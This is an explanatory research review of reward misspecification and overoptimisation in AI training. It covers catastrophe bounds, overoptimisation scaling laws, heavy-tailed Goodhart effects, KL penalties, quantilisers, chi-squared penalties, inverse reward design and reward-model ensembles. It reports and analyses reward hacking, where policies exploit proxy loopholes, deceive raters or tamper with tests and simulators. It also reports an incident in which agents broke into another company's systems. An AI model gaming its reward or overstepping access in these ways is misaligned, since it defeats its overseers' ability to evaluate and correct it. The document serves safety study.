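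This estimate seems to confuse the information needed to describe one outcome in full with the information needed to find *some* safe outcome. The first may be terabytes, but the theorem is about the second, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough, however long a full description would be. Finding a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They may well be that rare among all possible strings of data, since nearly all of those are noise. But a designer could exclude noise with a short rule. Such a rule doesn't help in the theorem because the theorem assumes that rewards are independent.

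Marklund and colleagues recognise that assuming independence is a limitation, and they relax the assumption in their second theorem. They divide outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and rewards are independent between cells. The agent then generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all beyond it. The bound keeps its form, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

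They argue that this hardly helps. If each policy's result is certain and all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of its members. But the bound depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose a cell in the worked case contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach the cell 63 percent of the time, and the bound falls from 8.5 million bits to about 13.

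Real tasks must lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on and nobody interferes with the safety systems" describes a vast number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could presumably bring about one of them in almost any environment. If a designer can specify that category of histories in a way that holds up under optimisation, the bound is no obstacle. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can, because the amount of generalisation is one of its assumptions.

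### Changing the premises

The designer in the worked case needed information about a million groups because the proxy was fixed before anyone knew which group would matter. If the agent could first report which group was attainable, the lower bound would be 8.5 bits. If the attainable group then changed a thousand times and the designer updated the proxy each time, the lower bound would be 8,500 bits. The information needed grows with the number of situations that occur if the designer corrects the reward as they arise, but with the number that might occur if the designer specifies the reward in advance.

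Marklund and colleagues agree that fixing the reward in advance is "clearly not optimal". They suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. They grant that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They leave to future work whether continual correction avoids catastrophe. That will depend on whether the corrections come before the harm.

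The theorem depends even more on the premise that rewards score only outcomes. In the toy problem, an uninformed policy meets the safety threshold, so a reward for following that policy would be safe without any information about the true reward, although it would only train the robot to fall over. Skalse and colleagues' globally robust proxy has this form, and the theorem does not apply to it because it scores actions.

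Many practical rewards fall between the two types. Marklund and colleagues apply their results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", which seems too broad. When a reward model scores a chatbot's answer, it largely scores the action itself, before the answer has had any effect on the world. The theorem applies much better to a reward for an agent that runs a company's software for a year. Even then, the record may show how the agent got its results, and a proxy can penalise a log that shows the agent tampering with a simulator. A sufficiently capable agent might avoid leaving such a log.

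No trained system maximises its reward exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) identifies three sources of error. A network of finite size can't represent every policy, finite training data differs from the real world, and the training algorithm stops before finding the best available solution. The paper concludes that a trained model almost surely doesn't satisfy its objective, however well the designer specified it.

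This weakens the prediction that the agent will find the proxy's worst loophole. But failing to maximise the proxy doesn't bring the agent closer to the true reward. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may fail when an insect appears somewhere else. Such errors add a second gap to the one between the proxy and the true reward. They may also shrink as systems improve, which is the case that worries Marklund and colleagues. They prove that, with weaker optimisation, a proxy can improve on V₀ however little information it carries. They consider it an open question when a trained system that no longer explicitly optimises anything is safe.

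Finally, the theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that maximising an arbitrary reward usually turns out badly. In the toy problem, good outcomes are by assumption rarer among attainable outcomes than among the results of uninformed policies. If half of all outcomes were good, the designer in the worked case would need only about 530,000 bits, and the bound disappears as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches V†. The argument for a large gap is the robot story, which is plausible but not conclusive. A robot rewarded for seeing a certain image could print it and hold it in front of its own camera. The danger would then depend on what else the robot did to stop anyone taking the picture away.

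### Could pretraining supply the bits?

During pretraining, before anyone trains them on a reward, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing is about what people want, admire and regret. If a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, the designer may need to add very little information.

The theorem applies regardless of who wrote the bits, so text that reflects what people value can count as part of the message, and the proxy may contain far more information than the designer's own labels. But a reward model can't carry more information about the true reward than its parameters can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained hundreds of models on increasingly large data sets until memorisation levelled off, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range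 of estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits, a reward model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits, some 3,000 times as many as the worked case requires. One with a trillion parameters could hold about 450 gigabytes. That isn't enough for even one of the millions of terabytes in Marklund and colleagues' estimate for the coding agent. If their estimate is right, no reward model of this size is safe to maximise exactly, no matter what it learned in pretraining. If the worked case is closer, storage isn't the problem. (These figures are rough, since the experiments measured how much models memorise about particular data and not how much they know about values.)

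Pretraining could also help by changing what the agent is uncertain about. An agent that already understands people doesn't treat the goodness of each outcome as independent of the others. For example, it expects poisoning a river to be bad even in a town it has never heard of. The theorem's independence condition then fails, and a very short message may be enough, such as an instruction to ask a language model whether the outcome is good.

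*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* took up a version of this idea after GPT-4 appeared to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. Part of the discussion was about what "human values" means. A language model can describe what people say they value, but this may differ from what they would endorse after much longer reflection. Another objection was that having a good description of human values doesn't make an AI system act on them.

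The second objection is less serious for a reward model, which only has to judge. But the theorem is about an agent that searches for whatever outcome the judge scores highest. A language model may judge rivers and lies very well in situations like those in its training data, but that is weak evidence about how well it would judge situations nobody has ever described. Some evidence also suggests that values in text don't influence a model as widely as one might hope. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on documents about well-behaved AI changed a model's behaviour on closely related tests, but on more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the results were much the same as after training on documents about badly behaved AI. These tests measured how the model acted, not how well it could judge, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

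### Endless signal, limited evidence

The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a similar worry in August 2026 by comparing where a policy and a reward model get their information. A policy can produce outputs indefinitely and receive a score for each, but a reward model can't produce its own evidence about what people want. It depends on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour and on hacks that someone has already recognised, and the hardest cases ultimately need a human decision.

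A policy can receive more signal from a reward model than the model learned from human raters, and training uses that extra signal even when the designer would consider it wrong. Suppose a reward model learns from a million comparisons. Each comparison provides at most one bit about the raters' preferences, so together they add at most a million bits to what the model already knew. A policy that then receives ten billion scores will learn a great deal about the reward model, including some of its mistakes, but it can't learn more about the raters' preferences than the reward model contains.

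Millidge therefore doubts that making the reward model as powerful as the policy, and training each against the other, can work indefinitely, though he expects it to help for a while. When the policy produces something ambiguous, somebody still has to decide whether it was a hack, and that can't be settled by adding computing power. He considers it more principled for a system to track its uncertainty about the reward and avoid actions that look disastrous under some plausible version of it, but notes that the designer would need information about which versions are plausible and how likely each one is.

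The argument shows that the two supplies of information differ, but not how quickly the difference becomes a problem. One human judgement might settle a single case or a million similar ones. Millidge allows that each bit from people may generalise much further than each bit the policy gets from its reward.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Millidge had argued for that possibility in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people can usually tell whether a situation is good long before they know how to bring it about. Young children, for example, know what they want but are bad at getting it. He also pointed out that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model, which suggests that pretraining already provides most of what the reward model needs. A reward model can also be designed to give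 low reward to anything it can't assess with confidence.

Caution wouldn't help in the worked case, where every outcome the designer hasn't listed looks equally unfamiliar. It could help a lot in practice, because ordinary good outcomes resemble one another and a reward model may recognise them. The comparison with proofs is less convincing. A proof checker applies exact rules, so it is right about strange proofs as well as familiar ones. A reward model can be right about nearly every output and still be a poor guide for a policy that searches for the exceptions. Millidge likewise warned in 2024 that a policy could find such errors if it optimised directly and without restraint against a reward model much weaker than itself, and he added that the reward model usually is much weaker.

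He was responding to the view, expressed in *A central AI alignment problem*, that an AI system's capabilities generalise better than its alignment with human values. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* is a more recent defence of that view. Almost any contact with the world provides feedback on capability, but feedback on values has to come from people. For example, a model that had learned to expect logarithms to start with the digit 2 would get inconsistent results when it used one to model a suspension bridge, and could then trace and correct the mistake. A model that had learned to be nice but also to make people depend on it could not learn from physics or logic that the second habit was unintended.

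The essay is mainly about the goals a trained system acquires, but the same asymmetry affects reward models. A coding agent can test whether its program works by running it, but a reward model has no similar way to test whether people would approve of the program. It can learn from people's reactions, which are evidence, but an agent rewarded for those reactions has an incentive to influence them.

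This doesn't mean that a lack of information explains the failures seen so far. Millidge's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As he describes it, the agents couldn't complete their task because files were missing, and they had no way to report this. He proposes giving them one. The verifier couldn't detect that the task was impossible either. Any language model asked whether it is acceptable to break into another company's computers would have said no, but the verifier didn't receive that judgement. He concludes that developers are probably still far from being limited by missing information about human values.

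## How does a proxy fail as optimisation increases, and does limiting the optimiser help?

The catastrophe theorem is about an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. Training stops well short of that, so a developer also needs to know how the true reward changes as optimisation increases. If it rises before it falls, stopping in time may be enough.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, called the "gold" score, as the true reward. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000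 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, one small proxy selected "A sponge". With 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about a pothole, whose gold score was 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic, and the gold scores are imperfect, since the pothole answer scored higher than "A sponge".

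Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β isn't the strength of a KL penalty). Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

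The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/2β, and the gain there is α²/4β. The paper plots the constants without printing their values, but if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples and gives a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles the maximum gain.

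The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more slowly than the best-of-n curve. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the results afterwards.

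Larger proxy reward models did better. β fell approximately with the logarithm of their parameter count, so each equal reduction in β required multiplying the parameter count by roughly the same factor. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters raised the initial gold score and reduced the gain from optimisation, but barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

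These experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### What later work adds

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the human comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the bias towards long answers changed the trade-off but didn't prevent the decline.

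Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and moved K nats from its starting point can then gain at most

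σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms have separate causes. Moving the policy K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those.

Suppose p is 0.01. The limit on the gain is then 3.9σ with 100,000 comparisons and 4.9σ with 10 million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about a quarter. Under the formula, the limit for 100,000 comparisons stops rising at 7.6 nats, which suggests optimising no further than that, because doing so adds risk with no prospect of improvement.

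To test the prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The highest gold score grew in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to tell which formula is right. √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. Returns to data diminish steeply under either formula.

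The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, so they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. The decline must come from proxies that are worse estimates.

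Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 data points in small simulated worlds, such as grids an agent has to cross, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. More optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of cases. That figure depends on how they chose the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

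### Why the tail of the error matters

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is U = V + X, where U is an output's proxy score, V is its true value and X is an independent error. If V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, outputs with a proxy score of u have an average true value of u/2. A higher score therefore still means a better output on average, however extreme the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can't explain the decline they saw. They attribute most of it to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

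Independent noise can cause a decline if its distribution has a heavy tail. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A normal distribution doesn't meet this condition, so it is light-tailed.

To show the difference, we keep V the same and replace the normal error with one whose probability density is (2/π)/(1 + x²)². It has the same mean and standard deviation as the normal error, but for large x, the probability of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³. The table gives the average true value of an output with a given proxy score.

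| Proxy score | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the true value rises and then falls towards zero, the average for an unselected output. This happens because the most likely source of a high score changes. If the true value and the error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each. But with heavy-tailed error, an error near 10 is far more common than a true value of 5, so an output that scores 10 is probably ordinary and its high score is probably due to error.

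Heavy tails also make such scores much more common. Fewer than one output in a trillion scores above 10 with the normal error, compared with about one in 4,500 with the heavy-tailed error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 samples therefore has an average true value of about 2.7 with the normal error, but only 0.3 with the heavy-tailed error. A developer who tested the two proxies on typical outputs might see little difference between them.

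*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It considers the average true value of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than above) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to what it was without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value.

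They then examined two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random text did too, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The texts they found had modest scores and were extremely improbable. Using the best of them 1 percent of the time would have moved the policy about 13 nats and raised its average reward by less than 0.03.

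This suggests light tails, although the evidence is about proxy scores, not the errors themselves. It also doesn't cover agents that act in the world. For instance, the errors available to a coding agent that can change its own test results might be far larger and easier to reach than any in a chat model's text.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy's outputs within the range where the reward model is trustworthy. But KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so a policy can make a very rare output enormously more likely while adding little to the penalty, as long as the output stays rare.

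In the example with the heavy-tailed error, outputs that score above 1,000 have a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Suppose a policy produces one of them 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.17 nats. If it instead produces, once in every 100,000 attempts, an output that scores above a million, the average still rises by at least 10 and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The average true value barely changes. With the normal error, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can't raise the average proxy score by more than 0.035.

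Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't help, because the policy can move to rarer and more extreme outputs. By contrast, if the true value and the proxy's error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty towards zero makes the true value grow without bound.

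The theorem doesn't imply that training will find these policies. A learning algorithm will probably never sample an output that occurs once in a billion billion attempts, so it can't learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds and that capping the reward would rule out this kind of failure. Any reward model that reads text of limited length has a maximum score anyway, so real tails can only be heavy up to a point. The theorem is best read as a warning that a small KL divergence alone doesn't show that a policy is safe.

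The penalty also helped less in experiments than one might expect. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but the policy was no better than one stopped at that distance. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### Quantilisers

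A more direct way to limit optimisation is to cap how much more likely *any* output can become, as Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions that its designer considers reasonably safe, such as the actions of a human expert. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So for any cost that is never negative,

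expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If one in a million base actions causes an unforeseen disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000 actions. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the proxy's score, so it holds whatever the tail of the proxy's error.

In the boat example, one run in 500 ends in the lagoon. A maximiser would end up there every time. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 1 percent of runs (q = 0.01) ends up there 20 percent of the time, which is the most the bound allows, and one that chooses from the top 10 percent (q = 0.1) ends up there 2 percent of the time.

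Best-of-n sampling provides a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. At n = 100, it selects the lagoon about 18 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such cap.

Whether a quantiliser does better than a maximiser depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing at random among outputs that score at least 3, which are the top 1.6 percent, gives an average true value of 1.3, while choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs gives 0.3. With the normal error, the top 1.6 percent averages 1.8 and the highest-scoring of 10,000 averages 2.7. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the tail can use a quantiliser to guard against heavy-tailed errors, but will get less true value if the errors are normal.

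The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human experts cause a disaster once in 1,000 actions, the bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.001 is 1, which gives no protection. The factor can also grow when an agent makes many decisions in a row. An agent that chooses from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. The designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once to whole plans, but then needs a base distribution over plans.

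### Stopping before the fall

Early stopping limits how long the optimiser runs, but it is hard to know when to stop without seeing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule by treating policies as points and rewards as arrows. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces because the environment restricts how often a policy can visit each state. Training first moves the policy in the direction of the proxy's arrow. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and with each further face its path turns further away from the arrow.

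Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's arrow is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. Any step within 60 degrees of the proxy's arrow is then within 90 degrees of the true one, so it can't lower the true return. A step at 70 degrees could be 100 degrees from the true arrow, which would lower the true return, or 40 degrees from it, which would raise the return quickly. The designer can't tell which, so the safe choice is to stop.

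In the experiments, stopping in this way prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, because a worst-case guarantee requires stopping even when the true reward would have kept rising. The guarantee also requires a trustworthy upper limit on the angle, and it doesn't hold if the designer assumes a limit of 30 degrees when the real angle is 50.

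### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), keep the penalty but change it to compare the policy with a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe the approach and build on it. The approach assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Anywhere else, they may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

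The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, written χ². To calculate it, take the ratio of how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state and action, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's visits. To see why this quantity is useful, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can gain at most √χ² from that error. If G is its gain in proxy reward, its gain in true reward is therefore at least

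(G − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise the numerator. Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy gains 1.5 in proxy reward. If χ² is 3, its true reward rises by at least 0.58. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.38, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

Squaring the ratio makes this penalty much harder to evade than a KL penalty. The policy that produced an output scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, but its √χ² is about 22,000.

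The method also compares the states a policy visits, not just the actions it chooses in each state. In the boat race, one unusual turn leads to the lagoon, and steering there may look much like steering anywhere else, so a penalty on actions could miss the change. A penalty on visited states would detect that the boat now spends nearly all its time in a place the reference policy seldom goes. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues found KL penalties on actions to be ineffective in some cases. They add that their own result also applies to KL divergence between visited states, so measuring states instead of actions isn't enough to avoid the problem.

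The bound guarantees nothing for a policy that does something the reference policy never does, since the ratio is then infinite. The designer also has to know r. Liu and colleagues report that across five environments, training against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation gave better worst-case returns than the chi-squared penalty. Over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, it also gave a higher average reward and varied less.

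### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues show that some optimisation can help even when the proxy carries very little information. Their agent knows its environment and chooses a probability for each policy, maximising λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a starting distribution. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. The starting distribution gives equal weight to all the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. Its average true reward is V₀, the pre-deployment value from their catastrophe theorem.

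Their theorem, Goldilocks' Law, assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the starting distribution differ in true value, since otherwise choosing between them could not help. Under these conditions, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that carries at most that much information about the true reward and still lets the agent do better than V₀ at some λ above zero.

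A short calculation shows why this is plausible. When λ is very small, the change in average true reward is approximately λ times the covariance between the policies' proxy and true returns. So if policies with higher proxy returns tend to have even slightly higher true returns, a small enough push towards them raises average true reward. Policies that exploit a loophole also gain a little probability, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

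The theorem doesn't prove that every proxy has a safe level of optimisation. It also doesn't determine how large that level is or how much better than V₀ the result will be. With very few bits of optimisation, the improvement could be too small to notice.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The fitted curves show that researchers can sometimes predict the peak, but only where they have a gold score to measure. Outside the laboratory, developers can track human ratings during training and stop when the ratings fall. This works for failures that raters notice, but it won't reveal the peak if the policy is learning to deceive the raters, because their ratings will keep rising.

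### What a limit costs

The main objection to limiting optimisation is that it also limits performance. Marklund and colleagues accept this, and describe reducing risk without sacrificing capability as an important open problem. A company that stops optimising early may also lose customers to one that doesn't. If enough companies fear this, a voluntary limit won't last.

Part of the reply is that a competitor who optimises past the peak gets a higher proxy score but a worse system. Stopping well short of the peak can also keep most of the gain. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the peak's value of d keeps three quarters of the maximum gain. With the invented constants above, that takes about 12 samples instead of 1,400. Performance can also come from a better starting policy, as it did for Gao and colleagues' larger model, which scored higher overall even though it gained less from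 optimisation.

This reply works best when customers can recognise a worse system. If they judge coding agents by whether the tests pass, they will prefer the agent that has learned to exploit the tests, at least until its code fails. The competitor may also escape the consequences of a failure, as when its agent damages someone else's computers. In these cases a limit would probably need the backing of law or an agreement between companies.

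The reply is also weaker for tasks where the starting policy almost never succeeds. If one in a trillion plans drawn from the base distribution would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 raises the chance of drawing such a plan to at most one in a billion. The case for reinforcement learning is strongest on these tasks, because it can build up behaviour that nobody would find by sampling.

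Developers can try to optimise further by collecting new human comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to the policy's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model gives a peak gain of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Covering the same distance in four stages would raise the gain to 3.2. The calculation assumes that distances add up across stages and that each new reward model is as good as the last, even though the policy it judges keeps changing. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail if the stages are too short.

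## Can a reward function be hardened before it is optimised?

Refitting a reward model between stages of training repairs the proxy after a policy has begun to exploit it. Designers can also do some of this work before training, by allowing for their own uncertainty about the true reward, searching for loopholes, or rewarding only what a program can check exactly. Each approach makes a proxy harder to exploit, but it usually gives the designer something else to get right, such as the set of possible true rewards or the wording of a theorem.

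### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind and may not have considered others. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues designed an agent that accounts for this by treating the written reward as evidence about its goal. How much the agent can infer from the reward depends on the environment the designer was picturing.

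In one example, a robot crosses open ground to reach a target. The designer pictures a map with dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward meant to keep the robot on the dirt. The robot then encounters a map that also contains lava, which the designer forgot about.

The agent assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they picture. For each candidate true reward, the probability that the designer would have written this particular reward is proportional to

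exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in the designer's environment),

where β measures how reliably the designer chooses (it isn't the strength of a KL penalty here). Bayes' rule then gives each candidate a probability. A candidate that favours grass becomes unlikely, because a designer with that preference would hardly have written a reward that keeps the robot on dirt. But candidates that differ only about lava keep the probabilities they started with. The designer's map had no lava, so the written reward produces the same behaviour there, with the same true return, whether lava is harmless or deadly.

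Suppose each square of dirt has a penalty of 1 and the designer's software gave lava a default penalty of 0. One route crosses four squares of dirt and three of lava, and the other goes around the lava on ten squares of dirt. A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava, for a total penalty of 4 instead of 10. A robot that uses inverse reward design still assigns some probability p to lava having a penalty of 100 per square. The expected penalty for crossing is then 4 + 300p, which is less than 10 only when p is below 2 percent.

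Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their agent more cautious still. It judged each route by the worst of the candidate rewards it considered plausible, so the robot goes round even if p is 1 percent, as long as the deadly candidate is among them. In their simulations, this agent crossed lava much less often than one that followed the written reward. But the robot will also go round a bridge the designer forgot about, because the agent is as uncertain about the reward for crossing it as it is about lava.

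A more serious objection is that the true reward may lie outside the set of candidates. If every candidate only assigns a penalty to each type of terrain, none of them can represent that one patch of grass is somebody's garden. Further evidence will then make the robot confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best, and planning for the worst candidate won't help, because none of them penalises the harm. Enlarging the set to include every possible reward doesn't work either, because some of those rewards condemn any given action, so a robot that planned for the worst of them would have no reason to prefer one route to another. The designer needs a set that includes the true reward but excludes enough others that the robot still has a reason to choose some actions over the rest.

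### Several reward models instead of one

Developers of language models can express similar uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models tend to agree about ordinary answers, because the data determine those scores fairly well, and to disagree about strange ones. Suppose five models score an ordinary answer between 0.9 and 1.1, and a strange answer at 3.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5. A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to produce the strange answer, while one trained against the lowest of the five scores would learn to produce the ordinary one.

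Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But the members sometimes shared a mistake, which a policy could exploit without causing any disagreement between them.

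A short calculation shows why adding models has limited value. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models removes 40 percent of the variance, and adding more models can never remove more than half. Models trained on the same labels will share any bias in those labels, such as a preference for long answers.

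Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble in one of their experiments, which used a small language model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The average true reward rose from 15.97 for the reference policy to 16.12 with the ensemble. Two methods that penalised the policy for moving away from the reference gained more than twice as much. This is one experiment with one small proxy, but it fits the earlier finding that ensembles help only a little when their members make the same mistakes.

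### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

One of those two methods was the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. The other was Liu and colleagues' own, which applies worst-case planning to a set of rewards that a single number defines. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The policy trains to achieve the highest possible return under whichever reward in the set suits it least:

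maximise over policies [minimum over rewards in the set of the average reward].

The minimum has an exact formula. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, as for the chi-squared penalty, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. G is again the policy's gain in proxy reward, and χ² its divergence from the reference policy. We can picture the policy's change in behaviour as an arrow of length √χ². Its length in the direction of the proxy is G, so by Pythagoras's theorem the length of the rest is √(χ² − G²). In the worst case, the remainder points directly against the rest of the arrow, and the change in true reward is

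rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

With r = 0.8, G = 1.5 and χ² = 3, this gives a gain of 0.68, compared with the 0.58 guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The gain is larger because the policy is no longer penalised for movement known to follow the proxy.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed while the true reward depended on commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The table gives the average true reward, and higher is better in every row.

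| Environment | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
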